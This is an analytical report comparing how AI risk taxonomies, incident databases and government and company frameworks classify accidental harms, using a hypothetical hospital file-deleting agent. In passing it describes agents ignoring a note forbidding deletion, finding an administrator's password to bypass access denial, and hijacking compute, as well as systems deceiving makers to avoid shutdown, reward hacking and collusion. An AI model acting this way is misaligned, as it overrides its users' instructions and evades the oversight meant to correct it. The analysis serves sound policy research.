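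In the "worse than expected" story, the makers of an email assistant expect it to have a large, beneficial impact. It suggests replies for more than a billion users and explains its reasons. It learns from which suggestions people send, and they send more when the explanations make them nervous, for example by warning that a friend might be jealous. After some years, a large part of the population is anxious about writing to anyone.

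The company in the story about willful indifference runs automated tests to attract more users. Its system learns to make users cause problems for each other that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the product is very profitable. Outside auditors cannot make sense of the system and find no fault.

The AI systems in the last two stories do much the same thing, since both gain from making their users' lives harder. The stories are of different types because people at the two companies thought different things.

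### One deletion with and without a warning

Suppose a company sells the hospital clean-up agent to 3,000 hospitals. One night an update to their booking software renames some folders, every copy of the agent deletes the appointment records, and thousands of patients miss treatment.

In one version, the company expected its agent to transform how hospitals store data. It tested the agent for a year and never saw it delete a folder that was in use. The company anticipated a major impact but no substantial risk, so the harm is Type 3. (It would be Type 2 if the company had thought of the agent as a minor tool for a few clinics.)

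In the other version, a tester warned the company before launch that renamed folders could trigger deletions at every hospital. The executives understood the warning but launched anyway, because a fix would have taken four months. The harm is now Type 4, although the agent's code and logs are the same.

The type does not depend on what the agent knew. If the agent had read a note in each folder forbidding deletion, its action would most likely count as misalignment rather than a mistake under Google DeepMind's definitions, but the harm would still be Type 3 or Type 4, depending on the company. An investigator who needs both classifications would have to record them separately.

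It can be hard to establish what a company expected, because a tester may have expected something that the executives did not. The law often avoids this problem by also considering what people should have expected. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, grades responsibility by what each party "knew or should have known". In his account, a company can be liable for a harm if its decisions made that category of harm foreseeable, even if nobody intended or predicted the particular output.

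If a rival company sold a similar agent without testing it and was sincerely surprised when it deleted the wrong folders, the harm would be Type 3, like that of the company that tested for a year. Hilbert's standard would separate the two, since anyone who sells a tool for deleting files should foresee that it may delete the wrong ones. A company can therefore stay out of the "willful indifference" type by not looking for problems, which is an awkward result for a taxonomy based on accountability, even though Critch and Russell were not proposing a rule for courts.

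### Is the tree exhaustive?

In a short post with the same title as the paper, Critch (2023) hoped the paper would make a good case for using logically exhaustive arguments to identify risks. The paper's decision tree is logically exhaustive because every question has a yes and a no branch, so any case that meets the starting condition leads to one of the six types.

Critch and Russell point out that Yampolskiy's 2015 taxonomy was not exhaustive, because it presumed that a system's creators shared one intention. Type 1 in their own taxonomy covers cases in which the creators don't, and Critch and Russell call it a "hedge" against gaps in the other five types.

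This hedge is a problem because it could apply to a great many cases. Hilbert describes a supply chain in which one company provides training data, a second trains a model, a third adapts it and a fourth deploys it. The clean-up agent could easily have been built this way. If none of the four companies is mainly accountable for it, the case is classified at the first question, and the fact that one company's executives ignored a warning no longer affects the classification.

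Hilbert would instead divide responsibility among the companies, though he concedes that each one's share is difficult to prove. He suggests borrowing from US environmental law, under which every company that contributed to a polluted site is liable unless it can show otherwise. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become too diffuse to have any force, and considers making some agents legal persons, which Hilbert thinks is unnecessary.

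Even some of Critch and Russell's own cases are hard to classify. In the arrest-prediction story, a group of scientists created the algorithm, so the answer to the first question could well be yes. Critch and Russell later cite the story as an example of a technology growing beyond its creators' likely intentions, which sounds like Type 2.

Repurposed technology is also hard to classify. The tree diagram gives an unexpected use of a research prototype as an example of Type 2, but the text discusses delivery-drone software altered so that the drones carry explosives under Type 5. Both can be right if the person who alters the software counts as a new creator. But a criminal who uses an ordinary product unaltered hasn't created anything, and the tree has no question about users. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems, distinguishes risks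 by the intentions of both the builder and the users, but notes that users' intentions are often hard to discern.

The question about expected impact comes before the one about intent to harm, so some deliberate attacks are classified with well-intentioned projects. Suppose a man builds an AI virus to destroy one former employer's files, and it spreads to half the businesses in the country. He didn't expect a major impact on society, so his virus is Type 2, like the stress chatbot that was built with good intentions.

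The tree therefore has a place for every case, but two careful people may disagree about which one. Critch and Russell acknowledge that being exhaustive does not make a taxonomy useful, since sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also be exhaustive.

### Choosing a safeguard

Critch and Russell want a taxonomy to reveal new risks or recommend helpful interventions. Their types are of some use to a regulator choosing interventions. Willful indifference calls for audits and enforceable rules, because better prediction will not help much when a company already expects the harm. When responsibility is diffuse, individual companies may be unable to see the pattern, so someone has to watch how systems from many companies interact.

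An engineer will learn less from the types, because they do not indicate which fix a product needs. The email assistant and the clean-up agent can both be Type 3, but the assistant needs a better measure of whether it is helping people, and the agent needs a limit on how much it can delete.

The paper's technical advice is not always under the type where an engineer would look for it. Under Type 2, Critch and Russell recommend *scope sensitivity*, which means that a system should usually act more cautiously when more copies of it are running. A bot can harmlessly persuade one person to spend lunch in Central Park, but a million copies doing this at once would make the park unbearable. The advice suits the clean-up agent well, since its copies could take turns instead of all working on the same night. But a company that had expected to sell to 3,000 hospitals would be dealing with Type 3,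 and could miss advice given under Type 2.

Timing is also a problem, because Types 2 and 3 cover harm that the creators failed to anticipate. Once an engineer has listed "renamed folders" as a hazard and the company has accepted that the risk is substantial, the harm can no longer be Type 3. If the company launches without a fix, the harm is Type 4. The engineer can prepare for surprises in general, with backups and a gradual launch, but can only assign a particular surprise to Type 3 after it happens.

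### Failures between agents that share a goal

Critch and Russell's first type covers interactions between systems but doesn't separate the ways those interactions go wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) does, based on the AI agents' goals. A failure to cooperate is *miscoordination* if the agents have the same goal and *conflict* if their goals differ. *Collusion* is unwanted cooperation, for example between pricing programs that are supposed to compete.

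Hammond and colleagues exclude risks that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, so one agent deleting a folder is outside their scope. But suppose a hospital has a clean-up agent and a backup agent, both meant to keep its records safe. The backup agent labels a folder "archived" to mean that it no longer needs copying. The clean-up agent takes the label to mean that a safe copy exists, and deletes the folder. This is miscoordination, because the agents had the same goal and each acted reasonably given its interpretation of the label.

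Hammond and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simulated driving. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the US convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), whereas models without this training failed in 2 of 40 (5%). The high failure rate is not very surprising, since the researchers chose incompatible conventions, and it does not indicate how often real agents will clash. However, the experiment shows that testing each driver alone would not have been enough to reveal this failure.

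They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating, while conflict and collusion may get worse. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, found some support for the first part. They gave 11 models 32 tasks designed to be easy for one model with all the information. They then split the information between two copies of the same model, which had to talk to each other, and measured the drop in the score:

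$$\text{collaboration tax} = \text{score alone} - \text{score as a pair}$$

The weakest models succeeded roughly half as often working together as they did alone. The drop was smaller for more capable models, but even the best ones tested did worse together. In many failed conversations, the agents invented facts, didn't ask each other for missing ones, or accepted an answer without checking it. Prompting them to avoid these errors recovered a substantial part of the loss.

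Sorting failures by mechanism like this makes them much easier for engineers to act on. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes an earlier study that sorted the failures of seven multi-agent systems into three groups: poor specification (about 42%), "inter-agent misalignment" (37%), and faulty checking or stopping (the rest). "Misalignment" here means agents failed to share information or made conflicting assumptions, which is quite different from Google DeepMind's sense. The study's researchers thought simple changes to prompts would not be enough. Sun and colleagues had more success with prompts, perhaps because their tasks were small puzzles.

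Hammond and colleagues discuss plain incompetence under their seven "risk factors", which include network effects and unstable feedback between systems, rather than as one of their three failure modes. In one of their experiments, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. It could correctly answer about 96% of factual questions about an article from the text at first, but fewer than 60% after eight rewrites. They list both this experiment and the 2010 flash crash, Critch and Russell's main real example of diffuse responsibility, only under risk factors. Their report can therefore include serious harms that don't belong to any failure mode.

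### Systemic risks from general-purpose AI

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) addresses errors even less directly. Based on a review of 86 academic documents, it lists 13 categories of large-scale risk to societies or economies and 50 sources of such risk. The categories are mostly areas of life that AI could damage, such as democracy, the economy and the environment, and none is for accidents. The "control" category is for misalignment, loss of control and rogue AI, so it would not fit a mistake an agent makes because a folder was renamed.

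Uuk and colleagues instead list errors among the sources of risk, including AI systems that cannot generate accurate information, systems that work too fast for people to correct them, and reliance on a few models that may all fail together. The last closely fits the clean-up agent at 3,000 hospitals. The category of risk depends on what the error damages. If the agent had deleted bank records, the risk would be economic, and if it had deleted electoral rolls, the risk would probably be to democracy. Hospital appointments have no obvious category because the taxonomy has none for public health.

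Both omissions are odd, because Uuk and colleagues use the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which mentions public health. They also quote the Act's examples, the first of which is "major accidents". One reason may be that they see systemic harms as usually gradual and cumulative, more like climate change than a sudden event. But they describe their list as a first version based on a rapid review, and say they are documenting what academics have written without judging how plausible it is. The missing category may therefore reflect what academics had written about, or how quickly the reviewers had to sort it, more than a view that accidents cannot be systemic.

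## Unintentional harm in the MIT repository and incident databases

The MIT AI Risk Repository also classifies other people's work, on a much larger scale than the review by Uuk and colleagues. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes the search used to build it, which looked for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. The search found 17,288 records, and software ranked them by likely relevance so that reviewers could stop after 7,945. The search and later expert recommendations produced 74 documents. The March 2026 version lists 1,725 risks from these documents, keeping as close as possible to the original wording.

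The team then built two schemes, one for causes and one for domains. They based the causal scheme on Yampolskiy's taxonomy and the domain scheme on the six groups of the 2022 DeepMind taxonomy, tried each on a sample of the risks, and changed it when something didn't fit. Failures of AI systems were among the most common risks that didn't fit the six groups, so the team added a seventh domain for them.

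### Who expected the outcome?

The causal scheme asks three questions about each risk. The percentages are shares of the risks that the team could code.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? | AI system 42%, human 38%, other or unclear 20% |
| Intent: is the outcome an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other or unclear 30% |
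| Timing: does it occur before or after deployment? | Before 13%, after 62%, both or unclear 25% |

These figures describe what authors choose to write about, and they change depending on which documents are included. According to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, the first release attributed 51% of risks to AI systems and 34% to humans. The drop in the AI share to 42% doesn't show that AI systems have become better behaved.

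The repository's "unintentional" category also excludes some harms that no person intended, because the scheme assigns intent to whichever entity causes the risk, and that can be the AI system. If an author describes a system that deceives its makers to avoid being switched off, the risk counts as intentional. Slattery and colleagues coded at least 8% of the risks as caused intentionally by an AI system. The International AI Safety Report would put many of these under malfunctions, as unintended harm, so its "unintended" and the repository's "unintentional" are not directly comparable.

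### Conflicting goals and lack of capability

The first six domains are discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors, human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Domain 7, "AI system safety, failures & limitations", contains about a quarter of all the risks. Two of its six subdomains together cover most of the harm a misbehaving system might do.

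| | 7.1: AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 7.3: Lack of capability or robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of source documents that cover it | 49% | 56% |
| Share of all risks | 7% | 8% |
| Caused by an AI system | 74% | 66% |
| Intentional | 52% | 5% |
| Unintentional | 14% | 72% |
| Intent other or unclear | 34% | 23% |

The short definition of 7.1 covers systems that act against ethical standards or human goals, especially the goals of designers or users. It mentions reward hacking, so the boat-racing agent that drove in circles for points would fall under it. The longer description is mostly about much more advanced systems that resist shutdown and gather power.

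Subdomain 7.3 covers systems that fail to fulfil their intended purpose. Slattery and colleagues say this can happen when a system lacks a skill, meets conditions unlike its training, receives unusual or hostile input, or has a bug or oversight in its design. A bug can also give a system a bad goal, as happened when one flipped OpenAI's reward, and a coder could defend placing that case in either 7.3 or 7.1, which covers AI goals that conflict with human ones.

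The reckless hospital agent, which reads the note forbidding deletion and disregards it, is just as hard to classify. It acts against its users' wishes, which fits the short definition of 7.1. But the title of 7.1 refers to an AI's "own goals", and this agent was pursuing the hospital's goal of freeing up storage. It was also able to read the note, though one could say that it lacked judgement, since 7.3 includes poor moral reasoning, such as a healthcare system that ranks patients efficiently but unethically. The coding instructions don't help further, because a risk that fits several subdomains goes in the single most relevant one.

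The short definition of 7.1 fits the reckless agent better, but its title probably leads coders to choose 7.3. *Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database covers the Replit agent, which reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. The incident's machine-generated labels are "lack of capability or robustness" and "unintentional".

The intent label has a similar problem. If the hospital agent foresaw that the clinics would lose their records, the definition counts the loss as intentional because it was an expected outcome of pursuing the agent's goal. Most people would call the loss intentional only if the agent had been trying to get rid of the records.

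### How familiar schemes fare in the repository

The repository's coding of schemes discussed earlier shows how much the coverage figures depend on wording. Slattery and colleagues found 7.1 but not 7.3 in the 2023 overview by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, although one of that paper's four risk groups is about accidents. The coders presumably put those accidents under "governance failure" or "competitive dynamics", since they found both in the paper.

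The repository does the reverse for Critch and Russell's decision tree, coding it under 7.3 but not 7.1. Its description of design oversights cites them for lab leaks and addictive products. "Lack of capability" is a strange label for an addictive product, which may work exactly as designed.

The marks also differ between editions of the International AI Safety Report. The 2024 interim edition has a mark for "overreliance and unsafe use" but not for 7.3, and the reverse is true of the 2025 edition. Both editions mention lawyers who trusted invented citations, so the change may reflect how the writers described the problem more than any change in the problem.

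The 56% figure for lack of capability therefore leaves out some frameworks that discuss accidents at length. Google DeepMind's scheme isn't counted because it is not one of the 74 documents.

### What counts as an incident

A repository of risks can include things that have never happened, but incident databases record events, so they need a rule for which ones to include. In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

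The OECD's definition treats malfunction as one of three routes to harm, and harm by any of them counts as an incident. The International AI Safety Report treats malfunction as a class of risk, which a writer has to distinguish from malicious use and systemic risk. The OECD's definition doesn't require that choice. If the hospital agent lost the appointment records by correctly following an instruction to delete unopened folders, engineers could disagree about whether anything malfunctioned, but the loss would still be an incident because it came from using an AI system. If a technician restored the records before any patient missed treatment, the event would probably be a hazard.

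The two best-known collections gather cases differently. The AI Incident Database curates incidents directly, while the OECD's monitor groups news reports, according to *Whose Risks Count* (2026), a comparison of 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures. The AI Incident Database belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit project. Experts and members of the public submit reports, and editors review them. The database held just over 750 incidents when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed it.

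The archive calls an event a "variant" if it has the same causes, harms and AI system as a known incident, and lists it under that incident. If one agent wiped the records of forty hospitals, the forty deletions might therefore add only one incident to the total.

### Counts by domain and intent

People have classified parts of the archive by hand, but a language model has now labelled all of it for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Incident Tracker. The initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 incidents.

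The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, an older, undated page, has the most precise breakdown. Malicious actors accounted for 35% of incidents and domain 7 for 22%, and the model tagged 51% of incidents as intentional. The page lists 426 incidents under malicious actors, including 329 frauds, scams or targeted manipulation. The 426 figure implies a total of about 1,200 incidents, with roughly 270 in domain 7.

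The MIT AI Risk Initiative's current overview, also undated, puts the intentional share at "about half". The remaining half is not all accidents, because intent can also be classified as "other". Malicious actors are still the largest domain, followed by domain 7.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* places the "overwhelming majority" of domain 7 incidents in 7.3. In the repository, 7.1 and 7.3 have almost the same number of risks. One reason for the difference is surely that authors write about advanced systems that do not exist yet, while the archive has only real events. Another could be that reckless agents are classified under 7.3.

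The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of incidents due to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share that were intentional and the share caused by humans both rose every year. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents.

The number of malfunctions can rise even as their share of incidents falls. If the archive gained 100 malfunctions and 100 frauds in one year, then 150 malfunctions and 350 frauds in the next, the malfunction share would drop from 50% to 30% while the number of malfunctions rose by half.

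Reporting is voluntary, and some events are much more likely to be reported than others. A fake video of a celebrity selling investments is public from the start. A hospital that loses a folder has good reasons not to report it, and may never learn that an AI agent deleted it. Suppose 1,000 accidental deletions and 500 deepfake frauds happen in a year, and 5% of the deletions and 20% of the frauds reach the archive. It will contain 50 deletions and 100 frauds, so deletions will be a third of the entries even though they were two-thirds of the events. The real reporting rates are unknown, so the tracker's "about half" cannot be corrected for this bias.

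### How the model assigns labels

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original tool, which Mylius built as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The tool sent each incident to a version of Anthropic's Claude twice. Claude first summarized the reports and chose the domain, subdomain and causal labels. It then rated the harm's severity from a structured list of harms, which left out the reports' commentary because it had contributed to wrong classifications. In spot-checks, the severity ratings for about 20% of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points.

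The model assigns the labels for intent and domain in the first step, when it can still see the journalists' commentary. Journalists covering a deletion may write that an AI "went rogue", or may repeat a company's description of a bug. Neither is good evidence of what the system expected to happen, and most articles contain nothing better. The tool records a short reason for each choice, so readers can at least check individual labels.

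### Do coders agree?

Two coders will agree on some cases by luck, particularly if there are few labels to choose from. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of cases on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the proportion expected by chance. If half of all incidents are intentional and the rest unintentional, two coders who guess at random at those rates will agree half the time. Coders who agree on 80% of cases then have a kappa of 0.6, and coders who agree on every case have a kappa of 1.

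Slattery and colleagues had a single reviewer code each risk, with discussion where needed. They did not formally test whether outsiders would make the same choices, but they recommend doing so. The nearest substitute is *Unmitigated* (2026), which applied the repository's 24 subdomains to passages from large companies' documents. It measured the overlap between two coders' labels. For example, if one coder chose both 7.1 and 7.3 and the other chose only 7.3, the score would be 0.5. Average overlap ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across pairs of human coders, and from 0.51 to 0.76 between a model and a human. These figures are not high, though corporate prose is often vague, which may explain part of the disagreement.

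Studies of incidents report better agreement. *Whose Risks Count* reports a kappa of 0.92 between a language model and a human coder on 100 incidents, and 0.88 to 0.90 between two models on the type of risk. The researchers had written a codebook in advance, which probably helped. However, both models came from Anthropic, so they may make some of the same mistakes. The labels also did not include intent.

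The two experts who labelled incidents for *RiskNet* considered causes as well as domains, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.74. A model had filled in the labels first, so some of that agreement may come from both experts accepting its labels. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* used a model to classify each incident three times and kept the categories that appeared at least twice. This removes inconsistent answers, but not errors the model makes every time.

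The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that its tracker's classifier agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and promises an article with the details. On another page, it still describes a systematic validation as unfinished. The initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight models with human consensus labels. For labels with a natural order, such as severity, it uses a form of kappa and the percentage of exact matches. For intent and domain, which have no such order, it uses only the percentage, which is not corrected for chance.

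A high percentage of matching labels could hide errors on the cases at issue here. Suppose that 20 of 300 incidents in domain 7 involve reckless agents and belong in 7.1, and the other 280 belong in 7.3. A classifier that puts all 300 in 7.3 will match the correct label 93% of the time but misclassify all 20 incidents involving reckless agents. Its kappa on those 300 incidents will be zero.

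## Accidents in government risk lists and summit declarations

Governments' lists of AI risks are much shorter than the MIT repository but have more influence on what officials test and regulate. Most lists since 2023 pair deliberate misuse with loss of control. The hospital agent that deletes appointment records by mistake fits neither category, because nobody attacked the hospital and an administrator could switch the agent off.

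### Britain's papers for the Bletchley summit

The first AI safety summit took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines AI safety as preventing and reducing harms from AI, a definition broad enough to cover almost any accident. These harms "could be deliberate or accidental" and could affect anyone from one person to the whole world.

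The summit's agenda was narrower. Officials chose two categories of risk: misuse, such as using AI in a biological attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing international and domestic processes. They did not put accidents as such on the agenda or refer them to another body.

A longer discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, groups risks under three headings: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Errors appear under two of them, and similar medical errors could fall under either. Hallucinations are a societal harm because false statements degrade the information people rely on, and one example is a system that suggests toxic substances as medicine. Medical algorithms that misdiagnosed patients or recommended the wrong prescriptions come under loss of control, as evidence that organizations already hand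 decisions to "misaligned" systems.

The paper also describes systems failing in conditions unlike those they were trained in, but as a "cross cutting risk factor", meaning something that makes other risks worse. This classification is reasonable, since safeguards that fail in unfamiliar situations also make misuse easier. But it means the paper has no chapter on systems that cause damage by accident. The paper warns that it omits many risks.

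An annex to the same paper does much better. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) lists eight categories of likely future risk, and three of them fit accidents:

- *Misapplication by a non-malicious actor.* The hospital gives the clean-up agent a job it cannot do safely.
- *Poor performance of a model used for its intended purpose.* The agent misreads the folder's name.
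- *Unintended outcomes from interactions with other AI systems.* The clean-up agent misreads the backup agent's "archived" label.

The annex lists loss of human control, overreliance and help for malicious actors as separate categories. It includes unintended side effects as a possible route to an existential threat, along with a misaligned model that pursues a dangerous goal such as gathering power. In either case, the AI system would need some control over something like weapons or financial systems, and countermeasures would have to fail.

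One of the annex's five scenarios for 2030 comes close to what Anthropic now calls recklessness. In it, open-source developers combine AI systems into agents that can plan and carry out long tasks. The agents put their objectives ahead of avoiding collateral damage, and they hijack data and computing power to complete their tasks. Most users try to avoid these side effects, some have accidents, and others use the agents to cause harm on purpose. The scenario was not a prediction, and its focus on open-source developers did not match the first well-known cases. Those were the 2026 intrusions into outside organizations' systems, which involved OpenAI and Anthropic. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* points out that both companies build closed models.

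### Declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

The annex came out on 25 October 2023, a week before the summit, but the final declaration did not include its accident categories. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed that substantial risks may come from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and that the harm could be serious or even catastrophic, whether "deliberate or unintentional".

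The declaration recognises unintentional harm but has no class for accidents. The only phrase that might cover the hospital deletion is "unintended issues of control", but it fits badly because the administrator never lost control of the agent. A broader reading would count any failure to do what people intended as an issue of control, but that would include a faulty spreadsheet formula. The UK government's press release makes the broader reading easier by omitting the words about alignment with human intent. The declaration places no duties on anyone, so a precise threshold of harm is unnecessary.

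At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers gave two main examples of severe risk: AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight. Sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. The commitments have no fixed list of risks, so a company could set a threshold for accidental damage by AI agents but did not have to.

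Governments did less to classify risks at later summits. The joint statement from Paris in February 2025, which the US and UK declined to sign, was mostly about access to AI, work, sustainability and international cooperation. India hosted the next summit, the "AI Impact Summit", in New Delhi in February 2026, which focused more on development than on the dangers of frontier AI.

### Unintended access in the White House accord

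The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does describe an unintended action by an AI system. President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed it after AI agents broke into other companies' systems. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company must have internal controls to ensure its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

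The quoted text requires neither a hostile goal nor a minimum amount of damage. If the clean-up agent met an "access denied" message and found an administrator's password to get around it, that would count even if it then deleted nothing. The original deletion was unintended, but it probably would not count because the hospital had given the agent access to the file server.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage from the accord's opening saying that companies need controls to ensure their technology "behaves as intended". That wording is broad enough to include the deletion, but it would also include advice to put glue on pizza.

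Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* paraphrases the clause as a requirement that AI systems not hack or access technical systems "unintentionally". The original covers access that people did not intend, but "unintentionally" sounds like access the AI system did not intend. An agent that steals a password on purpose to finish its task breaks the original clause but arguably not the paraphrase.

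The companies and their auditors will have to decide what "unintended" means in practice. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not establish a common auditor or testing method. The agreement is also voluntary, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing.

Six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have backed another recent declaration, the "Paris call for AI safety and security", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut systems down when things go wrong to prevent "cascading systemic risks". A duty to shut a system down works for accidents as well as attacks, because nobody has to establish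 first what the system was trying to do. A shutdown would help if copies of the clean-up agent were deleting records at one hospital after another, but not if they all finished within a minute.

### Accidents in binding and quasi-binding texts

A law has to specify which harms create duties, while a declaration can leave its terms vague. The EU, California and New York all define severe risks from advanced models. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

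| Text | Wording closest to an unintended agent action | How large the harm must be |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, recital 110 | Negative effects "in relation to major accidents" | A significant impact on the EU market, and able to spread at scale |
| EU Code of Practice | Humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | As in the Act |
| California's SB 53 | A model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", or committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
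| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025 | A model doing, without meaningful human intervention, what would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |

Suppose copies of the clean-up agent delete appointment records at 3,000 hospitals and 200 patients die as a result. The accident would meet the numerical thresholds in California and New York, and if the hospitals were in the EU, it would presumably have a significant impact on the EU market.

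The EU AI Act comes closest to naming this kind of accident, because its recitals mention major accidents and most people would call 200 deaths a major accident. But recitals explain how to read a law and create no duties themselves. The Act also defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a developer could point out that the risk of deleting a renamed folder isn't specific to them, since a ten-line script can do it too.

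Recital 110 also cites international work on AI risk, repeating almost word for word the Bletchley pairing of intentional misuse and unintended issues of control. The Code of Practice is closer to that pairing than to the remark about accidents. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and safety, so an accident can enter the assessment if the developer identifies it as a risk.

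California's definition could exclude the 200 deaths altogether. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they handle "catastrophic risk", and the number of victims is only half of the test. The model must also have helped someone with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or acted without meaningful oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. A mistaken deletion is none of these crimes. It would be hard to call it a cyberattack when the hospital had authorised the agent to delete files, and the agent evaded nobody if it stopped when told to. (The separate duty to report a loss of control that injures someone has a much lower threshold.)

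If the agent had read a note forbidding deletion and carried on, lawyers could argue that it evaded its user's control. But SB 53 was not written with that case in mind, and the argument might fail.

The first version of the RAISE Act offered a more direct legal test for separating the reckless case from the ignorant one. Recklessly causing a death is a crime in New York, so an agent that disregarded the note might have met the definition, while one misled by the folder's name would not have. Courts would have had to decide what recklessness means for software, which is hard. The final Act largely follows California's wording instead.

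### Two Chinese frameworks

The clearest counterexample is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization. It lists accident risks as a separate class, alongside misuse, loss of control and systemic risks. Accidents here include operating failures and bad judgements by AI systems in safety-critical settings such as infrastructure, so the deletion at 3,000 hospitals would clearly belong in this class.

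When the laboratory assessed leading models under the framework that month, its technical report covered seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between agents. All seven belong with misuse or loss of control, so naming the class did not immediately lead to tests for it.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* in September 2025. It sorts risks by whether they arise from the technology itself, its applications, or its wider effects on society. The framework has no separate class for accidents but covers them under technical risks, which include unreliable outputs and weak robustness. The 2024 version had already warned that hallucinations and mistaken decisions by models could threaten people's safety and property.

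### What AI companies track

The companies' frameworks, which put the Seoul commitments into practice, mostly list dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and automated AI research. It separately addresses misaligned systems that might undermine human control. Anthropic's 2025 thresholds covered weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research.

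None of these versions has a threshold for agents that cause damage while doing ordinary work. Anthropic does examine that behaviour and reports the results in its system cards, but there it treats recklessness as a problem to describe and reduce rather than a threshold that triggers stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's framework also focuses on severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. CrowdStrike's faulty update cost large US companies an estimated $5.4 billion, far below the financial threshold.

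### Why the lists leave accidents out

One possible explanation is that ordinary product-safety law already covers accidents. The British papers offer some support for this, but only by analogy. Officials explained that they were leaving bias, misinformation and automation to existing processes, and they could well have thought the same of accidents, though they didn't say so.

Existing law also covers accidents unevenly. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 2026, treat software as a product. A patient injured because of the deletion could seek compensation from the agent's maker. The hospital could not recover the cost of its records under those rules, which compensate only individuals and exclude data used for professional purposes. It would have to rely on its contract or other law.

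The documents give much better support to the idea that lists follow dangerous capabilities that people can test. The UK government set the summit's scope by looking for "the most potentially dangerous capabilities of AI", and the declaration likewise concerns harm from models' "most significant capabilities". OpenAI says it tracks a category only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either sudden or hard to reverse. Deleting the wrong files is plausible and can be irreversible, but it doesn't meet the "net new" criterion.

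The US government made a similar choice in 2026. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* reports that the White House completed a testing framework weeks after rogue agents had broken into real companies. The tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, which helps predict how much damage an agent could do. But a model that hacks well when asked may never do so unasked, and a much weaker one may delete a database by mistake.

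Frances Zelazny of Prove, an identity-verification company, raised much the same objection. She told PYMNTS that agents pursuing a goal can cross boundaries without anyone telling them to, so treating AI security only as a matter of bad actors misses the problem. Prove sells security products and has an interest in a wider definition of the threat, but the companies whose agents broke in had themselves said the models were not pursuing hostile goals.

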